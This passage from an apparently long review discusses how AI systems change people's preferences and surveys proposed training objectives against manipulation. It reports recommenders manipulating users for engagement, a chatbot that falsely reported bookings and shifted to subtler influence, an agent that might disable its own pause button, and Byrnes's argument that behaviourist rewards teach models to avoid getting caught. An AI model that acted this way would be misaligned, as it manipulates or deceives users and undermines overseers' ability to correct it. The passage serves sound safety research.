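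The same reasoning works in the other direction. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the man need not give equal weight to future values that he now thinks worthless. So when Alice makes her request, she can reasonably act on her present values and disregard what a soothed Alice would say. The soothed Alice can later disregard the request for the same reason. But an assistant that serves her before and after she is soothed needs a rule for handling both sets of values.

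Parfit holds that every part of a life counts equally in deciding what would be best for someone, but he accepts that it may be wrong for others to override a person's present desires, because this infringes their autonomy. On this view, an assistant might deliver the fast food even if it judged the food bad for Alice. But respect for her autonomy would not excuse an assistant that had first worked to make her want the food.

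### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which is in effect a rule about whose scores count. One of their test cases, adapted from Parfit's recollection of wanting to be a poet, concerns a man named Derek. His greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it would not make him happy, but he never gets round to it. His assistant could motivate him to write, but he would then find that he disliked the life of a poet.

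In the table, θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θₜ is the state at step t, and θ_H is the state at the end. P₀ is the probability of a state if the system does nothing. Bob starts with his original preferences, and Diana starts tired. The horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises, on average | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
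| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Influence | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the present step only | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | Influence | Push, then stop at the last step |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · r(θ, t) | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
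| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) for a chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

No row contains both "influence" for Diana and "leave alone" for Bob, because their situations are formally identical. Only privileged reward could yield different results for them, and only if the designer chose a different kind of θ* for each.

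### The person at the start: lock-in and the would-be poet

Initial reward scores the system only by the preferences Alice started with. This looks safe because the system gains nothing directly by changing her later preferences, and it does what she asked. But the system would keep refusing her fast food even after her health had recovered and she had thought the matter over.

Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*, meaning that a system keeps a person in the state they were in when it learned their preferences. Others use the term for the fear that advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under initial reward is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Asking for his preferences again every few months would not necessarily help, because he would repeat his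 earlier answers if he were still a conspiracy theorist.

Lock-in can also keep people from discovering new interests. In the soup kitchen, real-time reward led the robot to push the person towards onions, but initial reward has the opposite effect. A person who likes only plates might pick up an onion because it is on the way. The robot has a reason to stop them, even if the onion would help the team, because they might begin to enjoy onions and deliver fewer plates.

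Carroll and colleagues' example of Derek shows that an agent maximizing initial reward can also change the person whose preferences it is supposed to follow. The ambitious Derek gives poetry a high score at every step, even when the actual Derek, now a poet, scores it at −10. The best policy under initial reward is therefore to push him into poetry and keep him there. This would be true however unhappy he became, because the unhappy Derek's scores never count.

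Derek wanted to be a poet even if it meant giving up happiness, and that would be a fair defence of encouraging him once. It is a much weaker defence of a system that keeps encouraging him year after year, when he has tried the life and no longer wants it.

### The person at each moment

Real-time reward scores each moment by the judgement of the person as they are at that moment, which is why a system using it leaves Derek alone. But the system can still gain by making a critical person more generous, as Bob's case showed. Alice's assistant does the same if her satisfaction after being soothed outweighs whatever she loses during the soothing.

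Myopic reward is meant to prevent this by counting only the present step. This protects the original Bob, but a converted Bob stays converted because he asks for more conspiracy theories at every step. Derek is not protected even from the first push, because the ambitious Derek scores it and approves.

Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that would make the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have without the system. This rules out influence by definition, but in most of the researchers' examples the only policy left is to do nothing. The constraint would probably prevent an assistant from giving Alice the help she requested, since someone who eats vegetables for a year may well come to like them.

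### The person at the end

People often understand an experience better once it is over, and final reward relies on this hindsight. This works well with clickbait because a user who ends up disillusioned gives it a low score, so the system shows ordinary news instead.

A person's later judgement is a poor guide when the system can change the person who will make it. When the horizon is a single step, a system maximizing real-time reward leaves Bob alone, but one maximizing final reward converts him, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100 and the original Bob scores inaction at only 10. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to ordinary training on human feedback, where people rate a response after reading all of it. A response can therefore raise its own rating by changing the reader's mind.

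Under final reward, the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops. His old ambition returns, and he looks back on the unhappy years as what he had always wanted.

### The person without the system

The natural shifts reward scores a system by the preferences people would have had at each step if the system had done nothing. This allows for people outgrowing their old preferences, which avoids the simplest form of lock-in, and the system cannot raise its score by changing people so that they judge it more generously.

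But people don't always change for the better on their own. Suppose that without help Alice would have given up her diet by March. From then on, this objective scores the assistant by the preferences of an Alice who has given up, although she asked for help to avoid becoming that person. The objective doesn't protect Derek either. Left to himself, he would have stayed ambitious and written no poetry, so the objective scores every step by the ambitious Derek's preferences, and the assistant pushes him into writing it.

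### An idealised self

A designer who knew which version of a person had the best judgement could let that version, θ*, score everything. Many philosophers have tried to describe such a judge. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from 1952, is omniscient. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that AI should follow what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", and were more the people they wished to be.

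Nobody can ask such a judge a question, so the designer has to guess the answers. Even full information might not produce good judgement. Parfit recalls John Rawls's example of a man who prefers counting blades of grass, though he knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics. If we think the man's life is going badly, we are relying on a standard other than his informed preferences.

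Asking what a well-informed Alice would think settles some versions of her case. She would object if she had stopped worrying only because she misunderstood the risks. If she had understood them and decided that the food was worth it, she might agree, but we would still need to ask how the assistant brought her to that decision.

Choosing the right judge also doesn't guarantee that the person will stay like that judge. If the designer picks the ambitious Derek as θ*, the best policy still turns Derek into someone who hates poetry.

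### Requiring every version to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves, as a way to avoid choosing a judge. They call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total of the scores that θ gives. In other words, no version of the person may think that the policy is worse than the system doing nothing. Inaction always passes. To avoid choosing it needlessly, the researchers add a condition known as Pareto efficiency: the system may not pick a policy if another acceptable one is better for some version and worse for none. The name ParetoUD combines the two conditions.

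This is a more general form of Pettigrew's test that people should agree both before and after the change. It can permit influence even where the versions of a person disagree about what is best. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would rather be a cook and the future teacher would rather be a teacher, but both of them and the undecided Taylor think either career is better than remaining stuck. The assistant may therefore encourage either choice.

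In Bob's case, by contrast, only inaction passes. Each step of influence loses 110 points by his original preferences, so the original Bob vetoes any policy that includes one. For the same reason, Diana's trainer can't try to get her off the couch.

Alice may fare even worse. She rightly vetoes the soothing. But the assistant could soothe her, so the soothed Alice is also a version she could become, and that Alice might prefer no assistant to one that keeps refusing her fast food. If so, the soothed Alice vetoes the help that the real Alice requested, even though she will never exist unless the assistant soothes the real one. The more ways a system can change someone, the more versions of that person could object, so a highly persuasive assistant might not be allowed to do anything.

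A unanimity requirement can also permit influence that makes someone miserable. ParetoUD permits the system to make Charlie anxious about dehydration so that he drinks the two units of water he originally wanted, even though the actual Charlie ends up much worse off. Each possible Charlie, judging by his own target, prefers drinking two units to drinking one. The anxiety doesn't affect this comparison, because an anxious Charlie gives both outcomes a lower score and a calm Charlie lowers neither.

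Pettigrew has suggested replacing such vetoes with a weighted average of the different selves' preferences, at least in decisions people make about their own lives. An assistant that followed this rule could help Alice even if a possible future Alice objected. But someone would have to set the weights, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a person who revised them at every decision could keep making plans and then abandoning them.

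The researchers suggest that if inaction is the only option that passes, designers should consider whether to build the system. Inaction has drawbacks too, since Alice was ill when she asked for help. For some systems, it is unclear what would count as inaction. A recommender has to show its users something, and in the clickbait example the researchers count showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

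## Training methods meant to prevent influence on the other party

Most methods for training a system not to influence people compare what people come to want with what they would have wanted if the system had not acted, so these methods also need a baseline behavior to stand in for inaction. Shortening the system's time horizon or filtering its training data avoids this comparison, but each removed some kinds of influence and left or encouraged others. More ambitious methods change the reward.

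### Learning from logs how people change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before releasing a new recommender, a company should predict how it would change its users and train it with a penalty for changes that look unsafe.

A platform's logs record what users saw and chose, but not their preferences, so the researchers assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. They describe each item by a vector x and a user's preferences at step t by a vector u_t, and take the engagement from an item to be u_t · x, which is highest when the vectors point the same way. They assume that users choose according to the Boltzmann model, adjusted for how common each kind of item is in the feed.

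They then train a neural network on the logs. The network takes everything a user has seen and chosen so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. The assumed rule turns that distribution into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices in the logs. To predict well, the network has to learn how preferences change in response to what users see, although it never receives anyone's actual preferences.

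To test a new recommender, the researchers have it pick a feed for a simulated user. They sample the user's choice from the network's prediction, add the feed and the choice to the history, and repeat. They average many runs to forecast how preferences would develop. Another network infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices, so the researchers can estimate how the same user's preferences would have developed with a different recommender.

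The assumed rule is the weak point, because different preferences can lead to the same choices, as in the heroin model. In the researchers' tests, a moderately wrong rule made the estimates only slightly less accurate, but a more seriously wrong one reduced their accuracy further. The worse rules also predicted choices less well, so a designer would have some warning that the rule was wrong.

### A penalty for moving people away from safe preferences

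Carroll and colleagues pick two ways for preferences to develop that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them, rather than trying to define which changes are bad. In the first, preferences stay as they were at the start, which they call a very crude choice. In the second, which they call a natural shift, preferences develop as they would with a recommender that picks items at random. Ideally they would use the way preferences would develop in someone who could see and take in all the available content, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

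The distance between the actual and the safe development is

D = Σₜ E[u_t · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t]

where x_t is the item the user chooses, u_t is what the user now prefers, and u_t^safe is what the user would have preferred under the safe development. The distance is large when people enjoy things that their safe selves would not have enjoyed.

In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. If a recommender moves a user's preferences from 130° to 270° and then shows items at 270°, each item scores 1 by the new preferences and −0.77 by the original ones, so the distance between the two scores is 1.77 per step.

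Let r be the engagement by a user's present preferences, r₀ by their initial ones and r_N by their natural ones. If the designer subtracts both distances from r, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, the objective becomes

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · r + ν₁ · r₀ + ν₂ · r_N

The researchers weighted the three scores equally (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3), so the penalised objective is a mixture of real-time reward, initial reward and a version of the natural shifts reward. They describe it as a way to hedge their bets about whose judgement to trust.

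The formula compares scores, so it can give a distance of zero even when the preferences themselves differ. Suppose a recommender keeps a user's preferences at 130° when they would naturally have shifted to 80°. An item at 105° scores 0.91 under both sets of preferences, so the distance from the natural shift is zero even though the preferences are 50° apart.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. These preferences started around 130°, and users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Their choices were most predictable when their preferences were near 80° and especially 270°, so a recommender could get the most engagement by shifting their preferences to 270°. With random feeds, their preferences drifted mostly towards 80°.

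In the main test, called oracle training, recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the penalty used the true rules for how those users changed. The table gives total engagement per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Engagement judged by | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty | One step, no penalty | One step, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the recommender induced | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 6.20 |
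| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.99 | 3.61 |
| Natural shifts | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.01 | 3.10 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users to 270° and kept them highly engaged there with items that had almost no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of an unpenalised recommender that looks only one step ahead, though the researchers call the loss slight. A company that earns money from engagement would have a reason to weaken the penalty.

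The penalised recommender's feeds also suited the users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28), which is a mild form of lock-in.

A real company could not train this way, because it doesn't know the true rules and would have to train a possibly manipulative recommender on its customers. The researchers therefore repeated the training inside the network they had learned from logs. Under the true rules, the penalised recommender then scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 (in the order of the table), almost as well as before, while the unpenalised one scored 6.40, −1.24 and −1.83.

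The learned network was less reliable for auditing recommenders. It gave the first unpenalised long-horizon recommender a score of 2.05 on the natural-shifts measure, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but someone who saw that estimate alone might have concluded that the manipulative recommender suited its users fairly well.

These conditions were favourable because the network had seen plenty of data close to the natural-shift baseline. Half of the 10,000 logged histories came from a recommender that showed random feeds 80% of the time, which commercial platforms have little reason to do. The researchers also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase the recommender's reward, and they don't know how often this is true of real people.

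Even with perfect estimates, the penalty would apply to good influence as well as bad. A recommender that gives someone a lasting interest in astronomy may move them as far from their natural development as one that gives them a lasting interest in conspiracy theories. The researchers accept this for the sake of caution, because no list of safe changes will be complete.

### Cutting the path through the person

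A recommender penalised for influencing people will still do so if the extra engagement adds more reward than the penalty removes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes a training objective meant to remove the gain from influencing them.

They call part of the world *delicate* if designers would struggle to specify a reward for it and if deliberate action could easily do it harm. A person's political opinions are an example. During training, the agent evaluates each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action:

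value of a = U(a, Z_ā)

Here a is the action being evaluated, ā is the default action, U is the total reward, and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed after ā. In a causal influence diagram, using Z_ā cuts every path from the agent's decision to the person's opinions and leaves the other paths intact. The agent then has no control incentive over those opinions, because changing them doesn't affect the value it calculates. This has the same effect as treating the want as a constant in the ten-hour example.

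The paper's example is an agent that earns more for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but someone is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so to earn the 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as though the person would stay where they are whatever it does, so it expects to earn nothing from the short route and takes the long one.

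If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short route, because it plans from the current situation. This flexibility could be a problem with opinions. If a random action during training turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, an agent that restarts its comparison from Bob's current state would keep him one, even though it never had an incentive to convert him. The same can happen with initial reward.

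The method also doesn't stop influence that happens as a side effect. Suppose the posts a person finds most interesting today would also radicalise them. The agent shows these posts because the person would click on them given their present opinions, and the person becomes just as radical as if the agent had been trying to radicalise them.

The method is therefore safe only if undirected influence is unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives careless handling. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already face competing attempts to persuade them, but they know of no good way to prove that anything is stable. The experiment on X's feeds gives some reason to doubt that political opinions are stable, because the algorithm moved opinions within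 seven weeks, even though training may not have selected it for doing so.

The researchers tested the method in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. The outer loop, which copies the best recommenders, now scored each recommender as though it had not changed anyone's interests.

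Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted less with the method than without it, and the recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately. Interests still drifted, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it repeatedly showed people the same topics. Moving recommenders between copies of the audience had failed for the same reason. It slowed the drift at first, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift.

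A designer using the method has to supply the default by simulating a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how opinions usually develop, or freezing opinions at their current value. In the simulation, all three options reduced drift by similar amounts. If the default depends on the agent's decision, the incentive comes back.

The calculation also combines a world in which the agent took one action with a person who experienced a different action. Over more than one step, no experiment can produce that combination, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions about how people respond. The agent also still has an incentive to influence anything the designer doesn't list as delicate. In the news simulation, recommenders could still gain by attracting predictable users and losing the others.

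### A budget for influence

A designer could instead set a limit on influence, which no amount of extra engagement would allow the system to exceed. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's average preferences θ at each step under the system with those under a baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ with the system, average θₜ with the baseline)

where d is a measure of distance. They then require Δ(t) to stay below a cap δ at every step and the sum of all the Δ(t) to stay within a budget B.

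An agent that benefits from influencing the other party will tend to do so as much as its limits allow. In the ten-hour example with b = 0.1, an agent capped at 2 hours of influence would lower the number of hours the person wants by the full 2 and supply 4 hours, instead of the 0.83 it would supply without a cap. The person is much better off with the cap, but still gets less than the 5 hours they would get if influence were impossible.

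Because the total includes the distance at every step, a lasting change keeps using up the budget. If the budget B is 20, a permanent shift of 1 unit exhausts it after 20 steps, and a shift of 4 units exhausts it after five. This restricts lasting education as much as lasting manipulation. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast people change, but as written it limits how far they may be from the baseline at any moment. Limiting the speed of change would require comparing each step with the one before.

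Using averages also creates a loophole. If a system is equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right, their average position doesn't change, so the formula measures no influence.

The measured influence depends on the baseline, which the proposal leaves open. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would be 2 without a tutor and 6 with a human tutor, and an AI tutor raises it to 7. The AI tutor changes the pupil's interest by 5 if the baseline is no tutor, but by only 1 if the baseline is a human tutor. The same cap could therefore forbid the lessons under the first baseline and permit them under the second.

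A baseline of no intervention can also protect harmful behaviour, because helping a gambler to stop would count towards an assistant's limit on influence, while leaving the gambler alone would not. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction or violence. They suggest stricter requirements for systems that are persistent, personalised or highly influential, but they do not say how large the limits should be and report no experiments.

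A limit on how much the agent may change preferences would not necessarily catch the chatbot that reported bookings it had not made, since its users still wanted the same trips. The proposal has a separate rule that the expected factual error in beliefs that affect preferences may not increase from one step to the next. Enforcing this rule requires access to the facts those beliefs are about.

### Measuring what people could achieve

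Preferences are hard to measure, and it is hard to choose a baseline for them, which is a reason to leave them out of the reward. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that increases people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. The agent is not told which of those goals people have and does not try to infer them.

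In the version they tested, a person's power, measured in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ p(g)²

where p(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. Someone who can reliably reach either of two goals has 1 bit of power, and someone who can reliably reach any of eight has 3. Four goals with even odds of success give 4 × 0.25 = 1, and so 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options over uncertain ones.

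The researchers give each person a score of −2^(−W), with W in bits, and add up the scores. If a person can reach either of two goals with certainty, taking away that last choice lowers their score from −0.5 to −1. The agent can't make up for this by helping another person who already has at least 1 bit, because that person's score can't rise by as much as 0.5.

The formula doesn't include what a person actually wants, so the agent gains nothing by making Bob want something easier, as long as that doesn't change what he could achieve.

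Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The agent treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that an agent can learn to help a person without knowing the person's goal. The test provides little evidence about manipulation, since the agent could help the person only by opening up the grid.

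The agent needs a model of how people behave, because p(g) depends on their behavior, but it doesn't need a model of what they want. The proposal includes assumptions about how reliably people choose, how far they act from habit, which social norms they follow and what they expect of each other. These assumptions affect even simple decisions, such as how many options to offer. If each option serves a different goal, the best number is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. The agent would offer about 19 options to someone with β = 3 and about 2 to someone with β = 1. If it underestimated a person's β, it would withhold options they could have handled.

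If the agent can raise p(g) by changing one of these features of a person, it has a control incentive over that feature. Sometimes this is welcome, as when the agent teaches people to make fewer mistakes. But Heitzig and Potham point out that the agent might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would lead to outcomes in which everyone could achieve less. They suggest a further penalty for the difference between how people expect each other to behave and how they actually behave.

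They also found that the agent might disable its own pause button if it considered its help valuable enough. They are not sure this is undesirable, since the agent does it only when disabling the button increases people's total power. But the agent makes that calculation, and it could be wrong about how useful it is.

Rewarding an assistant for the range of goals a person can reach gives it no reason to leave that person's wants alone. If its advice turned someone into a conspiracy theorist, its score would be the same as long as they could still reach the same range of goals. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the same difficulty affects every proposal to help people achieve their goals or to increase their power. Human goals are partly undetermined and open to manipulation, and it is hard to find a principled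 line between advising people and manipulating them.

Alice's case is also a problem for this objective. She asked her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food, which would reduce her options. An agent that maximised her power would have to weigh the lost option against what poor health would later prevent her from doing. If it thought she would rarely order fast food, it might keep it available even though she asked it not to.

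### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

The rewards in all these proposals depend on what an agent does and on what happens, or would have happened, as a result. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Training on human ratings is behaviourist because the reward depends on the text a model produces, not on why the model produced it. A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking.

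Byrnes argues that behaviourist rewards teach a powerful learner to avoid getting caught. Suppose designers penalise an assistant whenever they catch it misleading a user. They will miss some cases, and in those cases misleading the user earns more reward. The rewards therefore favour a motive to be honest only when dishonesty would be noticed over a motive to always be honest. On this view, catching the assistant with staged temptations would not solve the problem. The assistant would be like a prisoner punished for several failed escapes, who still wants to leave but has learned which attempts fail.

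The argument mainly concerns future systems that would learn and plan much as the brain does. Byrnes thinks it extends to language models if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning. The booking chatbot switched to subtler influence when its training data was filtered, which fits the argument on a small scale. The switch doesn't show that the chatbot had a general motive to avoid detection, because the filter left the subtler conversations in the data.

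Byrnes's model for a better reward is human compassion. In a thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers someone a trivial treat in exchange for destroying a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. Most people would refuse. Byrnes argues that they would do so because thinking about the victims is itself unpleasant, even when the act has no visible consequences for the person acting. A behaviourist reward would not penalise an agent for the same act.

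This explanation leaves open why people do not gradually learn to stop caring about those they cannot see. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people and react to their suffering while they are physically present. When they are absent, the brain keeps using what it has learned but stops revising it, so harming an absent friend doesn't teach a person that such harm carries no penalty.

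With a gap reward, this would mean training the agent to recognise the other party's welfare from trustworthy evidence, and pausing that training whenever the agent could have staged the evidence itself. The fixed estimates that Mohamed and colleagues used are a small-scale version of this. But a designer would need a way to tell which evidence is trustworthy, even when a person the agent has already changed is physically present and sincerely content.

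Human compassion is also uneven, which makes it an imperfect model. A reader of the post replied that, for most of history, people who lived alongside slaves rarely objected to slavery, and that much of today's concern for distant strangers comes from culture and reasoning. If so, copying instinctive compassion would not be enough.

Making a reward depend on the agent's thoughts is not enough either. Some reinforcement learners get a curiosity reward, which depends on what they already know, and Byrnes thinks this makes them harder to align. A designer also needs to read the right thoughts accurately, because training could otherwise produce thoughts that only look good to whatever reads them. A reward based on written reasoning would have reinforced the motivated reasoning that Williams and colleagues found in their chatbot.

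Byrnes admits he has not worked out exactly how human social instincts escape the argument against behaviourist rewards, and he offers no training plan. When updates are paused, what an agent ends up valuing depends on what it happened to learn before the pause, so its behaviour is harder to predict than that of an agent that simply maximises a known reward.

A bigger problem, according to Byrnes, is that the ideas a designer would want to fix in place, such as human flourishing or helpfulness, are vague, and parts of the same idea can conflict in new situations. Byrnes's example is whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so might make the person happier but would also change what they care about most. Someone making that decision could think it over and consult their own moral reactions. An agent without such reactions would have only a fixed idea of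 flourishing, formed in simpler cases, and Byrnes suggests it might decide almost at random.
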